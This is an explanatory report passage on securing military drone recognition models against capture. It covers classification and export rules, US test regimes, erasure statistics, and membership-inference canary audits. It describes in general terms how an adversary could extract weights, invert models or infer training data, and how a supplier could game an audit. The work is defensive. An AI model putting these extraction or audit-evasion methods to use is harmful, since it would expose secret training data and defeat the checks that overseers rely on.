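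The table applies this guidance to the example. The judgements are tentative, because the guidance doesn't mention neural networks.

| Part | Is it CPI? | What else may protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson computer | No, if unmodified | Export licensing |
| Thermal camera | Not by default | Export restrictions for some countries |
| Public base model | No, if unmodified | Little, since anyone can download it |
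| Fine-tuned weights | Possibly | Classification, export licensing |
| Class list | Probably not | Classification, if the names reveal intelligence |
| Training images | No, because they are sensor data | Classification |
| Route and target coordinates | No, because they are operational information | Classification, operations security |
| Encryption keys | Probably not | Communications security rules |
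| List of decoys that fool the model | No, because it describes a weakness | Classification |

The weights are the hardest case. Woods explains that CPI in an operating system can exist only in custom hardware and software. Fine-tuning changes the public model, so the result no longer looks like an unmodified commercial product. An official could argue instead that weights are data computed from sensor recordings, and that sensor data is excluded. Treating the weights as custom software seems to fit the rule's purpose better, because they determine what the system can do, and an algorithm stored mostly as numbers is still an algorithm.

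Even on that reading, the weights have to provide a technical advantage. If the example recogniser performed about as well as models that other armies train on public images, it would fail that test, even though all 20,000 of its training images are secret. If the drone contained no other CPI, the anti-tamper directive wouldn't apply to it.

A very capable recogniser trained entirely on open-source images might be critical program information (CPI) even though it contains nothing secret. Anti-tamper measures would then protect the work that went into the model.

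Class names are easier to judge. "Tank" reveals almost nothing, but the name of a missile launcher its owner has never shown publicly reveals that American intelligence knows about it. Because the secret is what the United States knows, classification suits it better than CPI does.

A recogniser might also expose another programme's CPI. Suppose an American prototype vehicle has a secret method of hiding its engine heat, and the recogniser's developers include the vehicle as a class so that drones avoid attacking it. The vehicle programme may have listed the method as CPI. An analyst who tests the weights could learn how the prototype looks to a thermal camera and work out how to find it, even though the weights don't contain the method. The secret database of CPI could help the two programmes notice this risk, if somebody on the drone programme thinks to search for vehicles as well as software.

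CPI can exist in several copies, and anti-tamper protects only some of them. In Woods's example of a programmable chip, CPI may be on the developer's computer, the device that loads the software and the chip itself, but only the copy on the chip is a candidate for anti-tamper, because it leaves with the system. For the recogniser, this would be the copy of the weights on the drone. Cybersecurity and physical security have to protect the copies on the training server and the crew's laptop.

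Other policies may still protect the excluded material. The Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) reprints the Defense Department's instruction on programme protection, which requires engineers to manage risks including reverse engineering. The instruction refers to separate policies for classified information, controlled unclassified information (sensitive material below the level of a secret) and controlled technical information. A programme should therefore list both the technology that would help an adversary and, separately, the information that an adversary might recover from the drone.

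### Are weights trained on secret images secret?

US officials can classify information in two ways. In original classification, an official with the authority to do so decides that something new is secret. Anyone who then puts that information into another document has to carry over its classification. Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, calls this derivative classification, which includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. The Department of Defense's own rules are in its manual *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), last amended in January 2025.

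A summary of a secret report is also secret. The weights of a model trained on secret images are secret if they contain the classified information in a new form, but not if they are merely the result of a calculation that used it.

The case for treating the weights as secret is that they depend on the training images, and nobody can read through 25 million numbers to check that they reveal nothing about those images. Attacks also improve. A model that seems safe when a drone is lost may leak more to methods developed five years later, and the owner can't get the drone back.

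The argument against classifying every model that has ever processed a secret image is that a calculation can use secret information without revealing it. The average temperature of 20,000 secret images would normally disclose very little about any of them. The experiments described earlier suggest that an enemy could not recover near-copies of the images from the example recogniser, and that carefully trained classifiers reveal few individual training records. Classifying all such models would therefore include many that reveal nothing of value.

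Whether a model can be treated as unclassified probably has to depend on which fact is secret. A large recognition model may not reveal the background of one training photograph. But if the secret is a vehicle's heat signature, a model that reliably recognises the vehicle necessarily contains some of that secret. Treating such a model as unclassified is much harder to justify, even if nobody can recover a single picture from it.

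Under the same 2009 order, a collection of unclassified items can be classified by compilation if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification. For instance, 20,000 drone photographs could show where an army concentrates its flights, even if no single photograph is secret. If an analyst could use property inference to recover that pattern from a model trained on the photographs, the model's weights might deserve classification even though none of the images did. The Department of Defense's instruction on CPI already requires officials to consider compilation when they review the vulnerabilities listed in a programme's protection plan.

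No public official document seems to apply either idea specifically to model weights. The general rules may still cover weights, and individual programmes may have secret guides that settle the question. Outsiders can't tell whether different programmes reach the same answer.

Officials also have practical reasons to avoid classifying weights on cheap drones. Soldiers would need clearances and secure storage, and the army would routinely be flying secret material towards the enemy. Listing the weights as CPI would also add paperwork, because the instruction requires officials to report the loss or compromise of CPI. An army that loses hundreds of drones a week might prefer to leave the weights unlisted. This would be a sound decision if the developers had trained the model on harmless images, as ZIR's makers did, but a poor one if they had used secret images and the army only wanted to avoid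 the paperwork.

### Plans to train language models on classified data

The question became more pressing in March 2026, when MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the report's warning that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves".

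The Decoder reports that, under the plan, a company would place a copy of its model in an accredited data centre and train it there. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and the company's staff would need security clearances for access. The department intended to test the approach on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also describes training in a data centre cleared for classified projects.

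These arrangements protect the data during training. Owning the data doesn't determine who may hold the trained weights or whether they may later be moved to a less secure computer. Officials can handle a trained model under the same rules as its most secret training document if it never leaves the data centre, but they can't do that with a model that has to fly on an expendable drone.

Public reporting doesn't establish that anyone has begun training models on classified data. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that seven companies agreed on 1 May to deploy their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, but a model there can read a secret document to answer a question without any change to its weights. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early deployments of "military-tuned"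 frontier models, but developers can tune a model for military work using unclassified manuals and examples.

### The security framework in the 2026 defence law

The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework to protect the AI systems it acquires. The law covers model weights, source code, training methods, data used in development and software used to test whether a system is trustworthy. It therefore includes training data, which the guidance on CPI leaves out.

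The framework has to address theft, unintended exposure and tampering, and require security in proportion to the harm that could follow. The department must then change its contract rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems follow the framework. The strictest requirements cover the most capable systems and should give them protection similar to that of national security computer networks. The department also has to weigh the benefits of this security against how much it would slow AI development.

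It is uncertain how much this will help with captured drones. Theft and unintended exposure could easily include battlefield loss, but the contract requirements focus on companies. A contractor could secure its training servers and still deliver a drone with an unencrypted model file. A 25-megabyte recogniser is also unlikely to rank among the most capable AI systems, even if its training images are more sensitive than anything used to train a much larger model.

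The law sets no deadline for finishing the framework, but it required a progress update to Congress within 180 days. *CMMC For AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calculates the due date for that update as 16 June 2026. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Binders won't stop bullets*, later noted that the date had passed. Public evidence doesn't clearly show whether the department delivered the update, and it doesn't seem to have published the framework.

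A companion provision, summarised in the United States Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), called for a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a report on threats and protections by 31 August 2026.

Congress told the department to build the framework on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. CMMC is also under review. The department suspended its second phase in July 2026 after concerns about the burden on small contractors, according to *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026). This phase was due to begin on 10 November. The suspension will last while a task force reviews the programme, according to *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026). *Pentagon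 pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that officials were still going through contractors' suggestions in September.

The suspension doesn't cancel the duty to write an AI framework, but it makes delay more likely. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence law and took years to come into effect. Drone developers can't wait that long to decide what their drones store.

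### China's export catalogue

China publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies are barred from exporting or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, the commerce and science ministries added several AI technologies, including some for speech and personalised recommendations.

The catalogue names technologies in advance, whereas American officials decide what counts as CPI system by system. A list is easier for exporters to apply, but they can't tell from it what a particular model reveals about its training images, because that depends on how the developers trained the model.

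## How does a test plan cover capture and tampering?

US rules divide the testing of a military AI system among several groups. Anti-tamper evaluators try to extract protected technology from the device, cyber testers attack the working system, and operational testers measure how well the model performs. The public rules don't clearly require any of them to test what an adversary could learn about secret training images from the weights.

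### Anti-tamper evaluation

A programme that needs anti-tamper measures to protect critical program information (CPI) writes an anti-tamper plan. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the plan lists the CPI and the protection level it needs, describes the measures, and includes plans for evaluating them and managing keys. The military services then evaluate the measures independently of the programme, following Air Force guidance. The National Security Agency also confirms that the encryption matches the required level of anti-tamper.

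According to AcqNotes' *Testing for Anti-Tamper*, a page on a defence purchasing website, the programme manager writes the test plan and pays for the tests, which use actual or representative parts of the system. The plan supports the decision whether to begin production. A manager who is short of money could propose too little testing, but the department's anti-tamper executive agent, or an agent for one of the services, has to approve the plan.

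The directive contains no pass mark. It defines testing as assessing how far the protections meet the programme's and the department's requirements, and the detailed requirements don't seem to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weeks a protection has to withstand attack, or how many devices the evaluators may destroy while trying to defeat it.

### The AI cybersecurity guide

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) treats the model separately from the computer that runs it. The computer needs an authorisation to operate, which a senior official grants after reviewing the security risks. The model doesn't need its own authorisation, but its developers and security staff assess it through a process called Assess Only and add the evidence to the host system's authorisation package. This applies to weapons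 and small field devices as well as servers. For the example recogniser, the evidence would include test results, a list of software components, and details of the model's origin and training.

Adding a new model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation, although the official can require one. This suits developers who retrain every few weeks, but an update might be the first version trained on secret images. The new weight file would have the same format and size as the old one, so a team that looked only for software flaws could miss the change.

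Appendix B of the guide lists 23 threats to AI systems in use. They include extracting or inverting the model, inferring whether a record was in its training data, stealing intellectual property, and gaining physical access or full access to the model. For all 23, the appendix gives the same general mitigation of securing the system's surroundings with measures such as user identification, encryption, scanning and monitoring. Encryption may still work after a drone comes down behind enemy lines, but the owner can no longer monitor the drone or control who uses it.

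The guide names reverse engineering as a threat to systems in use, but the appendix has no separate entry for it. The appendix lists tamper resistance as a priority for designing a model, but not for deploying one. It also recommends an intelligence assessment of whether the AI system gives soldiers a technical advantage. If the system does, the rules on CPI and anti-tamper apply. Protection against capture therefore depends largely on that assessment, and the example recogniser might not qualify.

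The guide sets no universal standard for how much evidence is enough, and calls the appendix a starting point. The official has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That flexibility makes sense for a department that uses AI in both warehouses and missiles, but two officials could reach opposite decisions about the same leak.

### What the other testers look for

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect in February, requires cyber testing by teams independent of the developers before every authorisation decision. Programme managers must plan for disposable test articles where destructive tests need them, and testers can't leave out a component just because they expect it to fail. The manual covers much of what a captor would do. It lists reverse engineering as a type of test, calls for testers to assess anti-tamper measures,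 and mentions soldering equipment and logic analysers for getting data out of hardware.

The manual's advice on attackers copying AI models is much shorter: "Consider model extraction attacks." The same list mentions poisoned training data and "other attacks", but not what a copied model could reveal about its training data. Most of the manual concerns whether a system can keep performing its mission under attack, which no longer applies once a drone has been captured.

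The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire tests of AI systems. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, and they have to include "interrogation" and "extraction". The manual's glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, not copying a model. The performance measures the manual names are accuracy, precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real targets it finds), none of which measures leakage. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model fine-tuned on intelligence reports.

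| Testers | Question about the example recogniser | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-tamper evaluators | Can a captor get the key or the weights? | What the weights would reveal if a captor got them later |
| Cyber testers | Can an attacker disable or misdirect the drone? | Whether the drone still holds secrets after its mission ends |
| Operational testers | Does the model find tanks in realistic conditions? | Whether it learned details of particular secret images |

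Even if all three groups do their jobs well, the official could still approve the drone without knowing that its model's weights reveal the heat signature of a secret prototype.

The gap may be smaller than the public documents suggest. A briefing from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, lists a planned online appendix on cyber testing of AI-enabled systems and a restricted one on specialised equipment. The AI cybersecurity guide also tells security staff, data scientists, data owners and classification authorities to discuss the risks of combining information. Any of them could bring up the model's weights in that discussion.

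However, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Department of Defense's test office, describes methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging." The division of work has also been a problem since at least 2009, when a department presentation called test resources "still fragmented" across areas including anti-tamper and software.

### A test matrix for the example recogniser

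A test plan could cover capture by specifying what the enemy starts with, how long it has, and which secret it wants. The matrix below does this for the example recogniser, using illustrative times and numbers of units.

| How the enemy got the device | Condition | What the test team starts with | Time and units | Secret at stake | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield loss | Crashed, no power | Files on the storage chip | 2 weeks, 5 drones | Route, class names and model file | The team can't read any of them |
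| Battlefield loss | Soft landing, battery working | A running drone with its key in memory | 1 attempt on each of 59 drones | Decryption key | Every drone erases its key before the team can copy it |
| Battlefield loss | Repaired and restarted | The device and public manuals | 3 months, 20 drones | Weights | The team recovers no usable part of the model |
| Export | Working, with a valid key | Answers to pictures the team chooses | 6 months, 3 units | The recogniser's mistakes | A copy trained on the answers predicts those mistakes no better than a model trained without them |
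| Export | Opened, with power on or off | Storage, memory and processor | 12 months, 5 units | Weights | The team recovers no usable part of the model |
| Either | No device needed | Weights, settings and class names | 2 months | Facts about the secret images | The team learns no more than it could from a similar model trained without the secret |

The three-month limit after a battlefield loss suits a model that soon goes out of date. An export customer may own the system for years, so even a 12-month test may be too short. A secret image can stay sensitive for decades, longer than any practical test could run, so the last test gives the team the weights at the start.

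The team should receive the starting material for each test, even if it failed to obtain that material in another test. Otherwise, strong disk encryption might prevent the team from discovering that the weights are easy to read once the computer is running.

The recogniser would probably fail the test that uses only its answers, because distillation is hard to prevent once a customer has a working unit. The seller would then have to choose between exporting a less capable recogniser and accepting that the customer can learn to fool this one.

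### How many erasures are enough?

Suppose a drone erases its key in all ten tests. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − *f*)¹⁰. A drone that fails one time in five still has about an 11 percent chance of passing all ten.

For *n* tests without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence is

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

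The table shows what this would mean if an army lost 300 drones.

| Successful erasures, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Expected failures among 300 lost drones at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 29 |
| 59 | 5% | 15 |
| 299 | 1% | 3 |
| 17,500 | 0.017% | 0.05 |

The last row covers the limit calculated earlier for a model that every drone shares, about one failure in 5,850 losses. Confirming that limit would require crashing 17,500 drones, which nobody will do. Erasure tests can show that most drones will protect their own routes, but they can't realistically show that a shared model will stay secret.

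Requiring 59 successes also rejects many good designs. A drone that fails only 1 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of passing. Testers can support the same 5 percent limit by allowing one failure in 93 tests, which raises that drone's chance of passing to 76 percent. They have to choose this rule before they start. If they run 59 tests, see a failure and then decide to continue to 93, the 95 percent confidence no longer holds.

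The tests also have to resemble real losses. Cutting a drone's power on a workbench 59 times shows little about a drone that lands in a net with its battery working. If the testers divide 60 drones evenly across six kinds of loss, each kind gets only ten tests. Even if all ten succeed, the failure rate for that kind of loss could still be 26 percent. Using one drone repeatedly is cheaper, but could miss a fault that affects only some production batches.

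### Why readout needs a different test

The erasure calculation treats each lost drone as a separate chance of failure. This is reasonable when successful erasure depends on how the drone lands or whether its battery survives. Reading out the weights is different, because a method that works on one drone will usually work on every drone with the same hardware and software.

A team that fails to read the weights from 59 identical drones may not know the right method, so the result doesn't show that the enemy's chance of success is below 5 percent. Before ONEKEY found the flaw in the Jetson Orin's start-up software, testers could have tried other methods on 1,000 affected boards, failed every time, and wrongly concluded that the disk-encryption key was safe.

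Some readout methods work only occasionally, but the enemy can keep trying. If a brief voltage drop bypasses a security check once in 10,000 attempts and the enemy's equipment makes one attempt a second, the attack will almost certainly succeed within a day.

Money for readout tests is therefore better spent on skilled people and a wide range of methods than on many identical drones. A useful report would describe the methods the team tried, its equipment, how long it worked, how many units it destroyed and any partial successes, such as recovering the first layers of a network. The official can then compare the team's effort with what an enemy laboratory could manage, though this comparison is a judgement with no confidence level.

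### Testing as if the weights were already lost

At least one test should assume that the enemy has the weights. It could work like this:

1. The programme and the owners of the images write down the secrets they want to protect, such as the prototype's heat pattern or the share of images taken at night.
2. An independent team receives the exact model file that the drone carries, with its settings and class names, but not the training images.
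3. The team tries everything from reading the file's description to subtracting the public base model and reconstructing images.
4. A separate group that has the training data checks the team's findings.

The last step is necessary because a reconstructed image can look convincing but be wrong. The operational testing manual already requires programme managers to give testers access to training data, and directs test organisations to seek access to trained weights through contracts.

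The checking group also needs a comparison. To test whether the weights reveal the share of night images, the developers could train five pairs of recognisers, with one model in each pair trained on 50 percent night images and the other on 20 percent. The team would then say which model in each pair had more night images. If it were only guessing, it would get all five right about 3 percent of the time. The team could also study one model trained with pictures of the prototype and another trained without them. If it recovers the same heat pattern from both, the pattern probably came from its image generator or its general knowledge of vehicles. Testers should set separate error limits in advance for tests of individual photographs.

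This test produces useful information even if the anti-tamper measures later fail. It needs no drones, and the result applies to every drone that carries the same model. If done early enough, it can show whether expensive anti-tamper measures are worthwhile. A model may need little protection beyond encryption if an attacker could learn only what tanks look like from it. If the attacker could learn about a secret prototype, the model may be too sensitive to put on a drone.

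Testers could use the kinds of exercise they already run. In its cyber manual, the Department of War already asks them to report their use of "white cards", which let exercise organisers simulate events, such as an attacker gaining access, without carrying them out. Organisers could use a white card to declare that the enemy has copied the weights.

The main objection to testing is cost and delay. A two-month test could finish after the model has gone out of use. Delay can also lead to deaths. If onboard targeting adds about 60 percentage points to the success rate of strikes, as CSIS's rough estimates suggest, a force that launches 1,000 drones a month would have about 600 fewer successful strikes for each month it waited for its first recogniser. Few commanders would accept that delay to keep secret what share of the training images were taken at night.

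The objection is much weaker when drones already carry an earlier recogniser, because they can keep using it during the test. Programmes could also repeat the full test only when they change the base model or the training method, or add a new collection of secret images, and use quick automatic checks for other updates. A model trained entirely on open-source data needs only a check that its files contain no secrets.

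Testing less often carries some risk, because adding a few photographs of a prototype could create a leak that the previous version didn't have. Any update that adds photographs of a secret vehicle should therefore get its own test, even if the rest of the training set stays the same. If soldiers need the update immediately, the developers can release a version without those photographs and test the full version separately.

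## Can a membership-inference audit decide whether a model is accepted?

An official deciding whether to accept the example recogniser could ask how often an attacker can tell that a particular image was in its training set. Membership inference suits a pass mark because each guess is right or wrong, so testers can count the correct ones. Judging an image reconstructed by model inversion is more subjective. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) reports finding no existing framework that measured the risk of model inversion. A membership audit can catch crude memorisation, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could extract most of the recogniser's other secrets.

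### A draft requirement

A contract that only requires the model to "resist membership inference" is useless, because the supplier could run a weak attack on easy images and report that the model passed. A usable requirement has to specify six things.

| What to fix | Draft for the example recogniser |
|---|---|
| Attack | The likelihood-ratio attack, with 256 reference models |
| Attacker's access | The drone's weights, settings and class names, and the public base model |
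| Records tested | 6,000 thermal images of vehicles, of which training uses 1,000 chosen at random |
| False-positive rate | 0.1 percent |
| Highest allowed true-positive rate | 2 percent |
| Confidence level | 95 percent |

The 2 percent limit is a judgement. It falls between the 10.3 percent of members that Jebreel and Sánchez found after standard training on ten-class photographs and the 0.5 percent they found after careful training from a public base model. It isn't strict, because even if it held equally for all 20,000 secret images, an attacker who already had copies of them could still identify 400.

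### Inserting and withholding canaries

The 6,000 test images are canaries, records that testers deliberately put into training or keep out of it. The audit could run as follows:

1. The testers collect 1,000 groups of six images. The images in a group show the same type of vehicle in similar weather, but come from different flights so that none is a near-copy of another.
2. They pick one image from each group at random and mix these 1,000 into the training set with correct labels. They withhold the other 5,000.
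3. The developers train the recogniser as usual.
4. A separate team receives the finished model and all 6,000 images, and scores each image for how likely it is to have been in the training set.
5. The testers compare the scores with their own list.

The testers choose at random which images to insert and which to withhold, so the two groups differ only by chance before training. If the inserted images then score much higher, training is the likely cause.

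The canaries should be harmless images, so that the developers can install the audited model on the drone. If they instead install a model trained without canaries, the audit result applies only to their training method. Canaries can also reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) used 5,000 canaries in a set of 50,000 photographs. Their model was 76 percent accurate, compared with 78 percent without the audit.

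### Working out the result

Suppose the attack flags 40 of the 1,000 inserted images and none of the 5,000 withheld ones.

The earlier formula for erasure tests also works for false alarms. To show a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, with no false alarm, the number of withheld images needed is

*n* = log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

With one false alarm, the testers would need about 4,740.

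The same counts give a lower limit on ε, the differential privacy parameter. Rearranging the earlier limit on an attacker gives

ε ≥ log[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

The raw rates are 4 percent and zero, which would make ε infinite. Auditors avoid this by using a low estimate of the true-positive rate and a high estimate of the false-positive rate, as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) sets out. For 95 percent confidence overall, each estimate can be a one-sided 97.5 percent limit:

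- With 40 of 1,000 inserted images flagged, the true-positive rate is at least 2.87 percent.
- With none of 5,000 withheld images flagged, the false-positive rate is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/5000), or 0.074 percent.
- The ratio is about 39, and its natural logarithm is about 3.7.

A δ of 0.00001 doesn't change the answer at this precision. The result would contradict a supplier's claim to have trained the model with ε = 3, but not a claim of ε = 4. The true value could be far above 3.7, and the size of the test limits how high the lower limit can be. Even if the attack had flagged all 1,000 inserted images, the lower limit would have been only about 7.2. With 1,000 withheld images instead of 5,000, the original 40 hits would have given 2.1.

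This model fails the draft requirement, because the attack finds at least 2.87 percent of members at a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent.

Before declaring that a model passes, the testers should loosen the attack's cut-off until its false-alarm rate reaches the allowed 0.1 percent, then recount the members it finds. An attack with no false alarms may have used a very strict cut-off, and might find many more members with a looser one.

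| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least 30 inserted images score above every withheld image | Fail |
| At most 11 inserted images score above the 11th-highest withheld image | Pass |
| Anything else | Undecided |

At the looser cut-off, the testers can be at least 97.5 percent confident that the false-positive rate is 0.1 percent or more. With only 11 of the 1,000 inserted members above that cut-off, the upper limit on the true-positive rate is just under 2 percent. A model that leaked nothing would have about two above it. The requirement should also state in advance what happens after an undecided result, because a supplier who can keep repeating the audit will eventually pass by luck.

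### When all the canaries share one training run

These confidence limits treat every image as an independent trial. That is reasonable for the withheld images, which had no effect on the model. But the 1,000 inserted images all influenced the same weights, so the attack may succeed or fail on many of them together. If the results for any two inserted images have a correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 images provide about as much information as 91 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.01)). In an extreme case, a training method might memorise everything in one run out of 20 and nothing in the others. An audit of a single run would then miss the problem 95 percent of the time, however many images were inserted.

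Older audits avoided this by training hundreds or thousands of models, with and without one record. Steinke and colleagues proved that a single run can give a valid lower limit on ε if the testers decide whether to insert each canary by an independent, fair coin flip. The auditor then guesses the flips, and may skip difficult ones. With δ at zero, differential privacy prevents the finished model from shifting the odds on any flip from even to more than e^ε to 1, even for someone who knows all the other flips. Each guess is therefore right with a probability of at most

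e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 73 percent when ε is 1. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. For that to happen by chance 5 percent of the time, each guess would need to be right with a probability of about 83.6 percent. The lower limit on ε is then log(0.836 / 0.164), or about 1.6.

This proof requires the coin flips to be independent, but not the results. But it limits ε, while the draft requirement limits the true-positive rate. The testers should therefore repeat the whole training run several times with new random choices, which is feasible for a small recogniser.

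### How much leakage can audits detect?

Single-run audits usually detect much less privacy leakage than the proven limit allows. The table shows lower bounds on ε for image classifiers trained with differential privacy at four known settings.

| Audit | What the auditor sees | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues, 2023 | Every training step | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
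| Boglioni and colleagues, 2025, random canaries | Final model only | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Boglioni and colleagues, 2025, optimised canaries | Final model only | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.2 |

The last two rows come from *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), in which Boglioni, Liu and colleagues designed canaries that are easier to detect. They adjusted each canary's pixels so that a model's loss on it would be low if the model had trained on it and high otherwise. On clothing pictures at ε = 8, the lower limit was 0.06 with random canaries, 0.4 with mislabelled ones and 1.5 with optimised ones, the highest figure in any of their tests.

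*Detectability without Interference* (2026) presents another canary design and reports results similar to those from Boglioni and colleagues' canaries. Every design it tested found almost nothing at ε = 1. Results also varied widely between runs. In two sets of tests at ε = 10, the lower limits averaged 0.72 and 0.98, with standard deviations of about 0.4.

Adding canaries doesn't always help when the auditor sees only the final model. Steinke and colleagues suggest that the model may not have the capacity to memorise them all. Adding ordinary training images also weakened their audit, which matters for a recogniser trained on 20,000 such images. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the Steinke method's estimate falls short of the true ε even for a simple mechanism that only adds Gaussian noise.

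An auditor who can see every training step now does much better. Earlier methods reduced the evidence on each canary to a yes-or-no guess. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up how far each update moved the weights in the canary's direction. The totals for inserted and withheld canaries form two bell curves, and the distance between them gives a lower limit on ε. When the true ε was 8, the audit gave a lower limit of 6.7.

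They also tested whether audits could catch programming mistakes in training that was supposed to have ε = 8. An audit exposes a mistake if its lower limit on ε is above 8. The table includes a 2025 method by Mahloujifar and colleagues, in which the auditor guesses which canary of a pair was in the training set.

| What the program did | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
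|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained correctly | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Added half the necessary noise | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Ran twice as many steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Picked images twice as often | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

Only the newest method caught all three mistakes, although it relies on the totals following bell curves. It works well for a developer checking a claim of differential privacy, but someone with a captured drone has only the final weights, so the draft requirement should use an attack on those weights.

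A buyer who receives a finished model can't insert canaries into its training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for that case, using records known to be in the training data and others known not to be. As in the flawed language-model benchmarks described earlier, the two sets may differ in ways unrelated to the model. The method estimates how easily the records can be told apart without the model and corrects for it, which works only when the characteristics of the two sets overlap enough.

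### The case for a pass mark, and the objections

An official who accepts a military AI model has no standard figure for leakage. An audit with a fixed attack and fixed limits makes two suppliers' results comparable and lets another team repeat the test. Serious memorisation would be hard to miss, because if the recogniser leaked as much as the standard ten-class model in Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, the attack would flag about 100 of the 1,000 inserted images. The audit also needs no drones and can run before the developers finish the hardware.

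Attacks will improve, though. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) is a recent attempt to strengthen the attack used in audits. The owner can keep the canary list and retest old models as new attacks appear, which would at least show what models lost earlier may have exposed. A limit stricter than today's attacks require gives some margin, but nobody knows how much margin is enough.

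An audit's average result can hide a leak of the images that matter most. If an attacker could identify all 20 photographs of a secret prototype and no other training image, the true-positive rate over the full set of 20,000 images would be only 0.1 percent. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives the extreme example of a program that publishes one randomly chosen training record in full. That record gets no privacy, but an auditor who has to guess about many records does little better than chance.

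The owner can reduce this problem by testing sensitive photographs individually. Showing a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent by direct counting would take about 3,000 models trained without the photograph. One machine would need 12.5 days to train them at six minutes each, the training time for the small classifiers in Carlini and colleagues' tests. Fitting bell curves to the scores of a few hundred models takes less computation but is less certain at such low rates.

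A supplier could also train for the test, using something like Modi and colleagues' filter for suspicious-looking records to discard the canaries while the model still memorised real secrets. Testers can make this difficult by choosing canaries that look like ordinary training images, not revealing which ones they are, and running the training code themselves.

Ordinary-looking canaries may still be a poor substitute for the real secrets. A prototype might appear in 50 photographs, and the model could learn its heat pattern without memorising any single photograph. The testers could build ten pairs of mock vehicles with unusual hot spots and train the model on every photograph of one vehicle from each pair. An attacker who was only guessing would identify all ten of the vehicles used in training once in 1,024 attempts. This test is more realistic, but it can't measure a false-positive rate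 of 0.1 percent, because that would require about 3,000 withheld mock vehicles.

A membership-inference audit tests for only one kind of leak, and this objection has no good reply. A pass doesn't rule out that an adversary could reconstruct training images or learn the sensor's resolution, the share of night images or the list of targets. A model trained with strong differential privacy could pass easily even if a text file stored with it named a secret missile launcher.

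For these reasons, the audit is more useful for rejecting models than for accepting them. A clear failure shows that the weights reveal which individual images were used in training, and the developers should retrain the model. If the model passes, the official still needs the results of the other tests.

### Could a pass justify lower classification or export?

Passing a membership-inference audit could help show that weights trained on secret images don't reveal which images the developers used. That might matter if the vehicles in the images are familiar and the only secret is that an army has those particular photographs. A pass wouldn't help if the secret is a vehicle's heat signature, which the model needs in order to recognise the vehicle.

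Even in the favourable case, the audit has to test for the specific information that must stay secret. A recogniser that passes an audit on single images might still reveal that a whole reconnaissance flight was in the training data. To check for this, testers would have to include some whole flights in the training data and withhold others, and few armies could spare 3,000 flights to withhold.

Passing the audit doesn't allow the official who accepts the drone to lower the classification of its weights. That decision belongs to officials with authority over the classified images, and export needs separate approval from licensing and technology-release officials. Any of them could treat the audit as evidence, but a true-positive rate of 2 percent has no agreed meaning in classification or export rules. A failed audit would be more useful to them because it would be a strong reason to keep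 the weights as secret as the images.

No defence body appears to have published a maximum membership-inference success rate for accepting a model, though the evidence is limited. The Department of Defense's AI cybersecurity guide sets no such maximum and mostly avoids questions of classification, but it does expect officials to need agreed thresholds for model performance. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and its foreign partners name membership inference as a way that training data can be exposed. Another country, or a single weapons programme with restricted test standards, may already have set a limit.
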